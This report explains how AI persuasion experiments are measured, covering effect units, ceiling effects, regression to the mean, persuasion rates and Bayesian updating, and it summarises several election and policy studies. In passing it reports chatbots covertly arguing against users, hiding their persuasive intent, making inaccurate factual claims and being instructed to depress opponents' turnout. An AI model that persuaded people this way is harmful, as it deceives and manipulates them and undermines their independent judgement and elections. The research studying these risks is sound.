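# Measuring AI persuasion risk: prior beliefs, partisanship and inattention

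## What an AI persuasion experiment measures

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs, preferences or actions with AI-written text, usually in a chatbot conversation. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot and ask for their opinions before and after. A single conversation can shift political opinions a good deal. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks. Their opinions moved only about a tenth as far as those of other people who had one openly persuasive conversation.

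### How the experiment runs

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is probably the largest public study of AI persuasion. It reports three experiments with about 42,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and its procedure is a good guide to those used in the rest of the field.

Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Applicants first had to write a few sentences about the one thing they would change in the world, and a language model screened out anyone whose answer was incoherent, such as "I love dogs and cats." An attention check then asked participants to ignore the question in front of them and tick a particular answer. So the people who reached the experiment could follow instructions and were willing to write, which is not true of all voters.

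Each participant then gave an opinion on one randomly assigned issue, such as whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated the policy on three scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. They also explained their view in their own words.

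Then a computer randomly assigned them to groups. Most talked with a language model instructed to persuade them of a given side of the issue, or to make them agree more strongly if they already agreed. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A smaller control group also chatted with an AI, but about cats, office work or iPhones. Finally, everyone answered the same three questions again, and the researchers explained what the study had been about.

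The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion after the experiment between people assigned to the persuasive conversation and people assigned to the control. In this invented study, ten people say how much they support a charge for driving into their city centre.

| Person | Conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasive | 20 | 38 |
| 2 | Persuasive | 35 | 48 |
| 3 | Persuasive | 45 | 60 |
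| 4 | Persuasive | 60 | 57 |
| 5 | Persuasive | 80 | 87 |
| 6 | Control | 25 | 31 |
| 7 | Control | 30 | 28 |
| 8 | Control | 45 | 49 |
| 9 | Control | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | Control | 80 | 78 |

Both groups start with an average of 48. The persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, so the persuasive effect is 8 points.

The experiment needs a control group even though each person answers twice, because people's answers can change without any persuasion. The persuaded group rose by 10, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing an argument. Some people think of something new while writing their paragraph about the issue, and others clicked carelessly the first time. If a study recruits only people with extreme views, their second answers will tend to move back towards the middle whatever happens in between. In a study that runs for weeks, the news changes too. Random assignment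 spreads these effects evenly across both groups, apart from chance differences, so subtracting the control group's change from the persuaded group's removes them.

The answer from before the conversation is still useful, for a different reason. Real groups never start with exactly equal averages, and people differ far more from one another than a conversation changes any of them. Researchers therefore usually fit an equation of this form:

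after = a + (effect × treated) + (b × before) + error

Here "treated" is 1 for people in the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group, and the number that multiplies it is the persuasive effect. Adjusting for each person's starting point removes much of the noise from the estimate.

Some problems remain. If people annoyed by the chatbot drop out at a higher rate, those who stay will look more persuadable than the original group was. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, but their main results held when they assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. Politeness is harder to deal with. Participants who have spent nine minutes hearing the case for net zero can guess what the researchers hope to see, unlike those who have been chatting about cats, so some of the measured effect may be courtesy.

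The size of the effect also depends on what the control group does. In the same experiments, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an effect of 10.5 points compared with a chat about something else, but only 3.6 points compared with reading a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Both figures are valid, but the second measures only what the conversation adds to a written message. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind studies in which the comparison group read information cards that favoured one side, so the results measure what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading.

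### Points, percentage points and standard deviations

Studies report persuasive effects in at least three units, whose names can be misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues call a point on their 0 to 100 scale a "percentage point". So does one of the researchers behind a 2025 experiment, covered by Scientific American, in which more than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100. An effect of "10 percentage points" on such a scale could mean that everyone moved ten points and nobody changed sides, but a reader could easily take it to mean that ten people in every hundred changed sides.

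An effect in percentage points, in the ordinary sense, is a difference between shares of people. In the invented study, three of the five persuaded people (60%) end above 50, compared with two of the five in the control group (40%). The effect is therefore 20 percentage points, though the same data gave 8 points on the scale. This figure depends on how many people would otherwise score just below the cutoff for "agreeing". If the cutoff is 65 instead of 50, one person in each group scores above it and the effect is zero.

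The standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around their average. Dividing the effect by it allows comparison between studies whose answer scales differ. The control group's final answers have a standard deviation of about 21 points, so the effect of 8 points is about 0.37 standard deviations. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a real study of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, one version of the dialogue lowered belief by 11.62 points, or 0.57 standard deviations, and another by 9.10 points, or 0.46. These are before-and-after changes, not differences from a control group. Both results imply a standard deviation of around 20 points. On an issue that divides people more sharply, with a standard deviation of 30, the same drop of 11.62 points would be 0.39 standard deviations. The standardised effect is therefore smaller in a more polarised audience, even if each person moves just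 as far.

Standard deviations and percentage points don't convert at a fixed rate. In Kalla's experiment, the single overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations and the eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 0.034, a ratio of about eleven to one. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, Kalla reports the same two effects as 21 percentage points and 1, a ratio closer to twenty to one. The 21-point effect is surprisingly large, because if opinions followed a bell curve and the yes-or-no question simply cut that curve in two, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations could move at most about 14% of people across the line. Perhaps opinions were bunched close to the cut, or perhaps it is easier to persuade people to answer yes than to give a higher rating.

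Effects can be hard to compare even within a single study. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge people to sign real petitions. In the second of their two experiments, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standardised units. Because these figures are in different units, they can't show whether the conversations changed behaviour more than opinion. The study's argument rests instead on a correlation, which needs no common unit. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, those that raised support more did not tend to raise signing more (r = 0.05).

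Odds ratios, which Akbulut and colleagues use, are also hard to interpret without the baseline rate. An odds ratio of 2 could mean that the share of people who switch sides rises from 20% to 33%, or from 2% to just under 4%, and this difference matters when assessing the risk to an election.

### Persuasiveness, risk and manipulation

A persuasive effect, whatever its unit, measures persuasiveness, meaning how well a particular message worked on a particular audience in a particular test. Persuasion risk is the expected harm from AI persuasion in the world, and it depends just as much on how many people receive the message and what they do afterwards. For example, a leaflet that persuades one in 200 of its million readers changes 5,000 minds, while a conversation that persuades 20% of the 1,000 people who take part changes only 200.

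Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people into the conversation, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. That is cheaper, but not by enough to transform campaigning. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies because large audiences are so hard to assemble, though this could change as models improve and exposure gets easier. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one.

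Persuasion is not always harmful. A chatbot might talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or into giving up smoking. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) therefore distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They use "persuasion" as the umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, or instilling false beliefs, is a type of manipulation.

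The DeepMind researchers also distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. They argue that manipulation always involves process harm because it bypasses a person's judgement, even when nothing bad follows. They say rational persuasion can still lead to a harmful outcome, as when someone is persuaded by good evidence to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

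A persuasive effect measures how far opinions moved, not whether the persuasion was rational or manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. In the big British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which sounds like rational persuasion. But under that instruction only 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, whereas Akbulut and colleagues include transparent goals in their definition of rational persuasion.

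Keeping the AI's persuasive intent secret may not matter very much. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, though the estimate was imprecise and consistent with anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 2.5.

### From matching people to beating them

Early studies mostly asked whether AI could persuade as well as people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven of them, with 17,422 participants and models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some measured policy support, and others measured how persuasive a message seemed or whether people complied with it. None reported a standardised effect, so the reviewers calculated the gap between AI and human persuaders in standard deviations for each comparison, correcting for small samples. The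 average gap was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, so AI was about as persuasive as people were. This result doesn't show whether AI changed anyone's views or behaviour, because it compares AI with human persuaders rather than with a control group that received no message.

The average also concealed a great deal. About three quarters of the variation between results was more than chance would produce, and the choice of model, the topic and the format (a live conversation or a single message) together seemed to account for most of it, although seven studies are few to judge from. Newer models in live conversation have since pulled ahead. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, they moved opinions about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did, according to the summary by Tadepalli (2026),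 in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

The models can persuade, but three features of real audiences make it harder to judge how well a given score reflects persuasion outside the experiment. Many people already agree with the message, which leaves them little room to move up the scale and makes the score depend on who was in the sample. Many are loyal to a party and may weigh an argument by which side it helps as well as by how good it is. Outside a survey that pays them to read, many will also take in only part of the message or none of it.

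## How prior agreement changes a persuasion score

A chatbot arguing for a sugar tax may convert an opponent, win over someone undecided or make a supporter more certain. A persuasion score averages these effects, so it depends on how many opponents, undecided people and supporters took part. The same chatbot can score nearly twice as high with one audience as with another.

### One chatbot, two audiences

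In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's side, the effect was 15.2 points.

Both figures average over many versions of the chatbot. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers tested 19 models, ranging from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. They randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts. Some chatbots also received information about the person they were talking to. Others used additional persuasion methods, such as a second model that picked the most promising of at least a dozen draft replies. The preprint counted 76,977 participants, but the version published in *Science* corrects this to 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom had more than one conversation.

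Counting only people who initially disagreed raises the average effect by 5.8 points, more than most of these design choices did. Ten times more computing power in training raised the effect by about 1.6 points. Telling the model to use facts, instead of just telling it to be persuasive, added 2.3 points, and using personal information added 0.4. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of their training were 3.5 points apart.

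The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The effect rose to 15.9 points for the whole audience, close to the 15.2 points the average chatbot achieved among opponents. Someone who saw only those two scores couldn't tell a chatbot built for maximum persuasion from an ordinary one with a hostile audience. Among opponents, the combined version's estimated effect was 26.5 points in the preprint and 26.1 in the accepted manuscript. The manuscript still describes this as 74.3% above 15.2, which matches the preprint's figure, so the authors probably updated one number and missed the other.

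If opponents moved by 15.2 points and the average was 9.4, everyone else must have moved much less. If half the sample were opponents, for example, the other half would have moved by 3.6 points. The same chatbots would then score 12.3 points with an audience made up of three-quarters opponents, and 6.5 points if only one quarter were opponents.

### Ceilings and floors

One reason supporters move less is that they start near the top of the answer scale and have little room to rise. This can make a persuasive effect look small, which is called a ceiling effect. For example, a chatbot that raises every rating by 10 points, up to a maximum of 100, would move someone at 60 to 70, someone at 95 to 100, and someone at 100 not at all. If everyone starts at 60, the average rise is 10 points. If 50% of the audience start at 100, 30% at 95 and 20% at 60, the average rise is only 3.5 points.

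A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, as when a chatbot argues against a policy that people already rate close to 0. Floors can also hide progress with opponents. People who detest a policy and people who only dislike it may both answer 0, so a chatbot that moves someone from detesting the policy to disliking it may not change their score.

Ceilings matter a great deal in elections because so many voters have already made up their minds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans in August and September 2024 and randomly assigned each to exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Half were randomly assigned to discuss the policy that mattered most to them, and the other half the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate.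 Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for Harris) to 100 (for Trump) before and after the conversation.

The AI knew how each person planned to vote. The researchers told it to win support for its candidate, increase turnout among that candidate's supporters and reduce turnout among the other side's. At least half of each candidate's supporters began at 100 on the turnout question, meaning they were certain to vote. Among Trump supporters who were less than certain, the stated likelihood of voting was 4.0 points higher with the pro-Trump AI than with the pro-Harris AI. Among those already at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters, the corresponding differences were 5.2 and 0.5 points.

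These results also show why strengthening a supporter's commitment can matter. A Trump supporter at 100 on the candidate scale cannot score any higher, but might be only 60% likely to vote. The AIs raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidates' supporters, by 2.6 points for Trump and 2.4 for Harris. They were also instructed to lower turnout among the other side's supporters, but had no detectable effect on it.

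### Three national elections and a vote on psychedelics

In 2025, Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The Canadians took part before the federal election between Mark Carney's Liberals and Pierre Poilievre's Conservatives, and the Poles before the presidential election between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. This time everyone discussed a policy, and the researchers dropped the instruction to discourage opponents from voting. They also told some of the AIs to avoid facts, which made those AIs less persuasive. Unless noted, the figures below come from AIs with the standard instructions.

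In all three election experiments, everyone talked with an AI that favoured one candidate or the other, so there was no neutral control group. The main result is the gap between the two groups afterwards, which was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

The Canadian and Polish figures add together the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they don't measure the same thing as the 9.4 points in the British experiments, even though the numbers are very close. In Canada, people moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking with the pro-Carney AI and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after talking with the pro-Poilievre one. In Poland, each AI moved people by 5.2 points. A single chatbot therefore shifted opinion by about 5 points, roughly half the British average.

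In all three countries, the AI moved people further when it argued against the candidate they supported than when it argued for that candidate. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) also conclude that the AI was better at persuading opponents than at mobilising supporters.

News accounts disagree about which group of Americans moved by about 3.9 points. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The regression results in the supplement by Lin and colleagues support this. Lin and colleagues estimate the gap between the two AIs' effects on people with the same starting opinion. The gap was about 3.7 points for a fairly firm Trump supporter (one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average), but only about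 2.1 for an equally firm Harris supporter, so the pro-Trump AI probably did not move Harris voters by 3.9.

Judging by the same numbers, the pro-Trump AI appears to have gained very little among Trump's supporters. Most participants who already favoured the AI's candidate were at or very near the end of the scale.

The researchers avoided the ceiling in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, run in the week before the November 2024 election. They had the AI argue against anyone with a strong view, so that these people had room to move towards its position. They also included a control group of people with strong views. They randomly assigned people with less extreme views to an AI that argued for or against the measure.

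| View beforehand | People | What the AI argued | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | 99 | For legalisation | Control | 14.8 points |
| In between | 193 | For or against | People who met the opposing AI | 22.7 points |
| Strongly in favour | 209 | Against legalisation | Control | 5.6 points |

The 22.7-point figure for people in the middle is again a gap between two opposed AIs. If both AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points, which would put this group between the strong opponents and the strong supporters in how far they moved. They look like the easiest group to persuade if the whole gap is treated as one AI's effect.

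The strong opponents moved more than twice as far as the strong supporters. Both groups had plenty of room to move on the scale, so a ceiling effect can't explain the difference. Perhaps the supporters already knew more about psychedelics, or the arguments for legalisation were less familiar. The difference may also be due to chance, as there were only 99 strong opponents. Lin and colleagues deleted a sentence speculating about the difference after it was no longer statistically significant when corrected for the number of comparisons.

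### From 100 to 98

*Nature* has published the referee reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, along with the researchers' replies. One anonymous referee doubted that a committed voter's move from 100 to 98 means much. The referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of 50, and wanted the paper to say so if few or none had.

The researchers agreed that shifts at the extremes probably wouldn't change votes, but they didn't say how many people crossed 50. They pointed instead to a separate question about how participants would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after conversations with the pro-Trump AI. In Canada and Poland, the changes were around 10 percentage points among people who hadn't initially supported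 the AI's candidate.

The voting question is probably more useful than a count of people who crossed 50 would have been. Vargiu and Nai, who also reviewed the paper, pointed out that a score of 50 might mean that someone likes both candidates equally, dislikes both equally or isn't interested in either. In Canada, a person could also prefer Carney to Poilievre but plan to vote for a third party, then switch to Carney without crossing 50.

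The 2.1 percentage points are a net change, so they don't show how many people switched sides. Two people in every hundred could have joined Harris while nobody left, or five could have joined while three left. Some of those who joined may have been supporters who had not been planning to vote. The American AIs gained about as many votes among people who already preferred the candidate the AI argued for as among people who preferred the other one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the AIs changed opponents' preferences and made supporters more likely to vote.

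A move from 100 to 98 could matter if many conversations added up to a large shift. Lin and colleagues tested only one conversation per person, so their results don't show whether this happens. In Kalla's study, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion very little, which is some evidence that small shifts don't add up, though an openly persuasive chatbot might change opinion more over the same period.

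### The persuasion rate

Economists have a measure that takes account of how many people were left to convince. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow set it out in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence* (2010), a review of research on advertising, political campaigns and the media. Their persuasion rate is the share of people not already in agreement whom a message converts, among those it reaches:

persuasion rate = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

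- yT is the share of the treatment group who agree afterwards (or who vote, donate or do whatever else the message urges).
- yC is the share of the control group who do so.
- eT is the share of the treatment group who actually received the message.
- eC is the share of the control group who received it anyway, perhaps from a friend.
- y0 is the share who would agree if nobody received the message.

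The first fraction is the effect per person the message reached. Multiplying it by 1 / (1 − y0) gives the effect per person reached who didn't already agree.

In a typical chatbot experiment, everyone in the treatment group has the conversation and nobody in the control group does, so eT is 1, eC is 0 and y0 is the same as yC. Suppose that 40% of people agree without the conversation and 46% agree after it. Out of every 100 people, 60 were left to convince and the chatbot convinced 6 of them, so the persuasion rate is 6/60, or 10%. If agreement rises from 80% to 86%, the effect is again 6 percentage points, but only 20 people in every 100 were left to convince, so the persuasion rate is 6/20, or 30%.

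The formula can also adjust for people who miss the message. If only half the treatment group read a leaflet and agreement rises from 40% to 43%, the effect is 3 percentage points, but the persuasion rate is again 10% (0.03 / 0.5 / 0.6).

The formula uses shares of people, so it can't be applied to a 6-point effect on a scale from 0 to 100. The voting answers in Lin and colleagues' experiments allow a rough calculation, using before-and-after changes because there was no control group. About 49% of the Americans who talked with the pro-Harris AI already planned to vote for Harris, so a rise of 2.1 percentage points gives a persuasion rate of about 4%. About 29% of the Canadians who talked with the pro-Poilievre AI already planned to vote for Poilievre's party, so a rise of 7.2 percentage points gives a rate of about 10%. The Canadian effect was more than three times as large as the American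 one, but the persuasion rate was only about two and a half times as high, because a larger share of the Canadian sample didn't already plan to vote for the side the AI favored.

The persuasion rate assumes that the message doesn't turn any supporters away. Suppose 40 of 100 people agree at first, and a chatbot converts 10 of the other 60 but puts off 4 of the original 40. Agreement rises by 6, so the formula gives 6 out of 60, or 10%, although the chatbot converted 10 of the 60, or about 17%. The error can be worse when most people already agree, because there are more supporters to lose. If 80 people agree at first, and the chatbot converts 6 of the other 20 but puts off 4 supporters, the formula still gives 10%, while the true rate is 30%.

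High levels of agreement also make the persuasion rate less precise. If the measured effect is 1 percentage point too high, the rate is 1.7 points too high when 40% of people already agree, and 5 points too high when 80% do.

The formula also does not make different audiences fully comparable. When 80% of people support a policy, the remaining 20% may be unusually stubborn, so converting three in ten of them could be harder than converting three in ten non-supporters in a more evenly divided public. The rate counts an undecided person and a bitter opponent the same, whereas the log-odds scale used in Bayesian models accounts for how far each is from being convinced.

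### Choosing the issues

When researchers choose which positions a chatbot will argue for, they influence how many people already agree. Hackenburg and colleagues took ten positions from YouGov opinion polls for their first set of conversations. They looked for a range of subjects and a balance between left and right, and they sought moderate public support to avoid ceiling and floor effects.

This is a sensible way to compare models, since differences between them are easier to see when people's opinions have room to change. But the resulting effect applies to issues on which public opinion isn't settled. The same chatbots would probably have scored lower when arguing for a policy that nearly everyone already supports.

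For the later conversations, the researchers collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and used GPT-4o to remove those that were irrelevant to British politics, too specific to Britain or about named people, which left 384. GPT-4o then wrote another 360 positions across 15 areas such as health, immigration and defence, half of them leaning left and half leaning right. The researchers removed unclear or unsuitable items by hand, leaving 697 positions, or 707 with the original ten. They did not select these later issues for moderate support, so the set is a better guide to political argument in general. It still gives every issue similar weight, whereas a campaign would concentrate on the few that might win votes.

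Some experiments have good reason to use issues on which people are known to be persuadable. For example, researchers testing whether the label "this message was written by AI" weakens persuasion need messages that persuade people without the label. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled messages can then be fair. But the size of the effect in either group is a poor guide to the effect on a typical political issue, because the researchers chose the issues for their large effects.

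Lin and colleagues let participants choose the topic that mattered most to them, expecting this to make the AI more persuasive. A referee suggested that this might make it less persuasive, since people often have firm opinions on subjects they care about. The researchers agreed that this was possible and added that people might already have heard most of the arguments on the topic they chose. They recommended that future experiments assign topics at random.

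Their two American experiments show how much the subject can matter. The gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump AIs was 2.9 points. On a ballot measure about psychedelics, the gap between the opposing AIs was 22.7 points, though the researchers measured it only among people without strong views. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, and probably few had thought as much about regulating psychedelics. A benchmark of ballot measures like this one would make AI look far more dangerous to democracy than a benchmark of presidential candidates.

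Familiarity may also help explain why the AIs had larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the American presidential election. Lin and colleagues offer two other possible reasons: both countries have more than two major parties, and the AIs in the American experiment may have been less persuasive because they tried both to win opponents over and to discourage them from voting.

### Regression to the mean

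Supporters may have no room to move further towards agreement, but studying only opponents can overstate persuasion. Extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle without any persuasion, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Selecting people by their survey answers can create an apparent change in opinion, because an answer reflects a person's mood and attention as well as their opinion. Suppose everyone in a large group has a settled support level of 30 for a proposed road, but on any given day is equally likely to answer 10, 30 or 50. A researcher who wants to study opponents keeps only those who answer below 20, so everyone in the study starts at 10. When they answer again, a third give each answer and the average is 30. Support appears to have risen by 20 points, even though no one was shown an argument.

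A control group solves the problem if its members are opponents too. If the researcher randomly assigns half of these people to a persuasive conversation and half to a chat about cats, the same drift alone would raise both halves to 30. If the half that heard the argument ends at 38, the persuasive effect is 8 points. A control group drawn from the general public wouldn't work, because its average wouldn't start out extreme and so wouldn't drift back.

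In the Massachusetts experiment, the regression in Lin and colleagues' supplement predicts that a strong opponent who rated the psychedelics measure at 0 beforehand would rate it at about 6.7 afterwards in the control group, and at about 21.6 after talking with the AI. Comparing ratings before and after the conversation would suggest an effect of nearly 22 points, but the persuasive effect was 14.8. The estimate of the 6.7-point drift in the control group is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 12 points, but some drift is expected among people who start at the bottom of the scale.

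The election experiments had no neutral group to reveal such drift. Lin and colleagues found that Polish participants who had been certain to vote became slightly less certain, which they attribute to regression to the mean. The same explanation may apply to another Polish result, which they attribute to the AI. When the pro-Nawrocki AI had to argue without facts, Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival. Many committed supporters start near the end of the scale, where random variation can only move them towards the other candidate. To know whether the AI put them off, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of Nawrocki supporters who talked about something else.

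The 3.9-point shift among Trump voters may include some drift too, since the study measured each candidate's supporters before and after the conversation. Comparing Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI with those who talked to the pro-Trump AI avoids this problem, because both groups should drift equally. That comparison gives the gap of about 3.7 points, but it can't show how much of the gap came from the pro-Harris AI persuading people and how much from the pro-Trump AI maintaining their support for Trump.

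## How a Bayesian audience would update

Bayes' rule is a probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence. It separates the strength of an argument from what its audience already believed. Voters don't do this arithmetic in their heads, but the formula gives a useful baseline for how far people would move if they judged the evidence only by its strength.

### One piece of evidence, three starting points

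Bayes' rule is simplest when beliefs are expressed as odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A belief of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, and a belief of 5% to odds of 1 to 19.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what a person believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they believe after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that charging drivers to enter a city centre cuts traffic, and the evidence is a trial in which traffic fell. If charges work, traffic might fall in 60% of trials. If they don't, it might still fall in 20%, for other reasons. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3.

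| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% | 8.6 points |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 points |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 points |

All three people saw the same trial and gave it the same weight, but the undecided person gained about three times as many points as the sceptic and four times as many as the believer.

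Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so evidence of equal strength shifts every Bayesian's log-odds by the same amount. Here the shift is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The sceptic goes from −2.94 to −1.85, the undecided person from 0 to 1.10 and the believer from 2.20 to 3.30.

Ranking chatbots by percentage-point change can put the weaker case first. If one chatbot raises undecided people's confidence in a claim from 50% to 75% and another raises sceptics' confidence from 5% to 20%, the first scores 25 points and the second 15. But a Bayesian audience would need a likelihood ratio of 3 for the first change and 4.75 for the second, so the second chatbot made the stronger case.

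Coppock (2019), a draft of the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, gives a real example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 30% to 81% among Democrats and from 88% to 98% among Republicans. The rise among Democrats was about five times as large in percentage points, but the shifts in log-odds were fairly close, at 2.3 for Democrats and 1.9 for Republicans. The approval figures are shares of people rather than one person's degree of belief, but log-odds still account for how little room Republican approval had to rise.

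The same evidence also moves opponents more percentage points than supporters, even when nobody is at the end of the scale. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises someone at 30% by 26 points and someone at 70% by 17.5. This may explain some of the gap Hackenburg and colleagues found between people who disagreed with the chatbot and everyone else.

### Agreement is not probability

Most persuasion studies don't ask for probabilities. A person who rates their support for a sugar tax at 70 out of 100 isn't assigning a 70% probability to a claim. Support depends on values as well as facts, so someone can be sure that a sugar tax would cut obesity and still oppose it as meddling. Log-odds make most sense for questions that ask for a probability, such as "How likely is it that this tax would reduce obesity?"

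Answers of 0 and 100 cause a different problem. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so a Bayesian who gave a claim no chance could never change their mind. Survey participants who answer 0 do change their minds, as strong opponents did in the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics, so their 0 evidently meant "strongly against" rather than "impossible".

Researchers can replace 0 with a small number, but the result depends heavily on the number they choose. If someone moves from 0 to 10, the implied likelihood ratio is 11 when the 0 is treated as 1, 22 when it is treated as 0.5, and 111 when it is treated as 0.1. Careless answers also have a larger effect near 0 and 100. Moving from 99 to 98 implies evidence about twice as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, whereas moving from 50 to 49 implies almost no evidence. The referee worries about committed voters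 who slip from 100 to 98, and a log-odds score could make such slips a main finding.

### Where people end up and how far they move

The claim that priors drive belief could mean that priors predict people's final beliefs, or that priors determine how much people change their beliefs. The first can be true when the second is false. Here are four people's ratings before and after each of two invented messages.

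| Before | After message A | After message B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 40 |
| 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 60 | 65 | 65 |
| 80 | 85 | 80 |

Message A raised everyone's rating by 5, so the prior perfectly predicts each person's final rating but is unrelated to how far they moved. Message B raised the strongest opponent's rating by 20 and left the strongest supporter's unchanged. The correlation between ratings before and after the message is 1.00 for A and 0.996 for B, so it barely distinguishes a message that worked equally on everyone from one that worked mainly on opponents.

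A high correlation between earlier and later opinions is therefore no evidence that people resisted a message. To find out whether priors changed the distance moved, researchers need to compare the persuasive effect at different starting points, which means adding a term to the equation from the first section:

after = a + (effect × treated) + (b × before) + (c × treated × before) + error

If c is zero, the message moved people by the same amount whatever their initial rating, and if c is negative, it moved people with low initial ratings more than those with high ones.

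The answer can also depend on the scale. In the traffic example, the prior affected how many points each person gained but not their log-odds shift.

### Parallel updating

In many experiments, people with opposed views move in the same direction by similar amounts after the same message. This pattern, called parallel updating, is the main claim of Coppock's book (2022). Its 2021 draft separates a strong form of the claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak form, that no group moves away from the message. Coppock accepts that the strong form is easy to refute. Both forms cover facts and arguments but not announcements of which party supports a policy, which can push the two parties' voters apart.

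One of Coppock's examples is a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. On a seven-point scale, the article moved Republicans recruited online 1.13 points towards the tax and Democrats 0.54 points. Coppock calls this clear evidence of persuasion in parallel, and it supports the weak form. But Republicans moved about twice as far, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.59 points, which has a standard error of about 0.25.

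An experiment on the minimum wage shows how much a judgement of "similar amounts" can depend on the question. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) showed 1,169 Americans pairs of short videos. The table compares people who saw two videos supporting a higher minimum wage with people who saw one supporting it and one opposing it.

| View beforehand | Change in preferred minimum wage | Change in support for a rise (1 to 7) |
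|---|---|---|
| Opponents | $0.60 | 0.77 |
| In between | $1.51 | 0.55 |
| Supporters | $1.40 | 0.35 |

Supporters moved more than twice as far as opponents in dollars, but less than half as far on the seven-point scale. A ceiling effect probably explains much of this difference. Supporters who saw one video on each side averaged 6.3 out of 7 on the scale, but about $12 out of a possible $25 on the dollar question.

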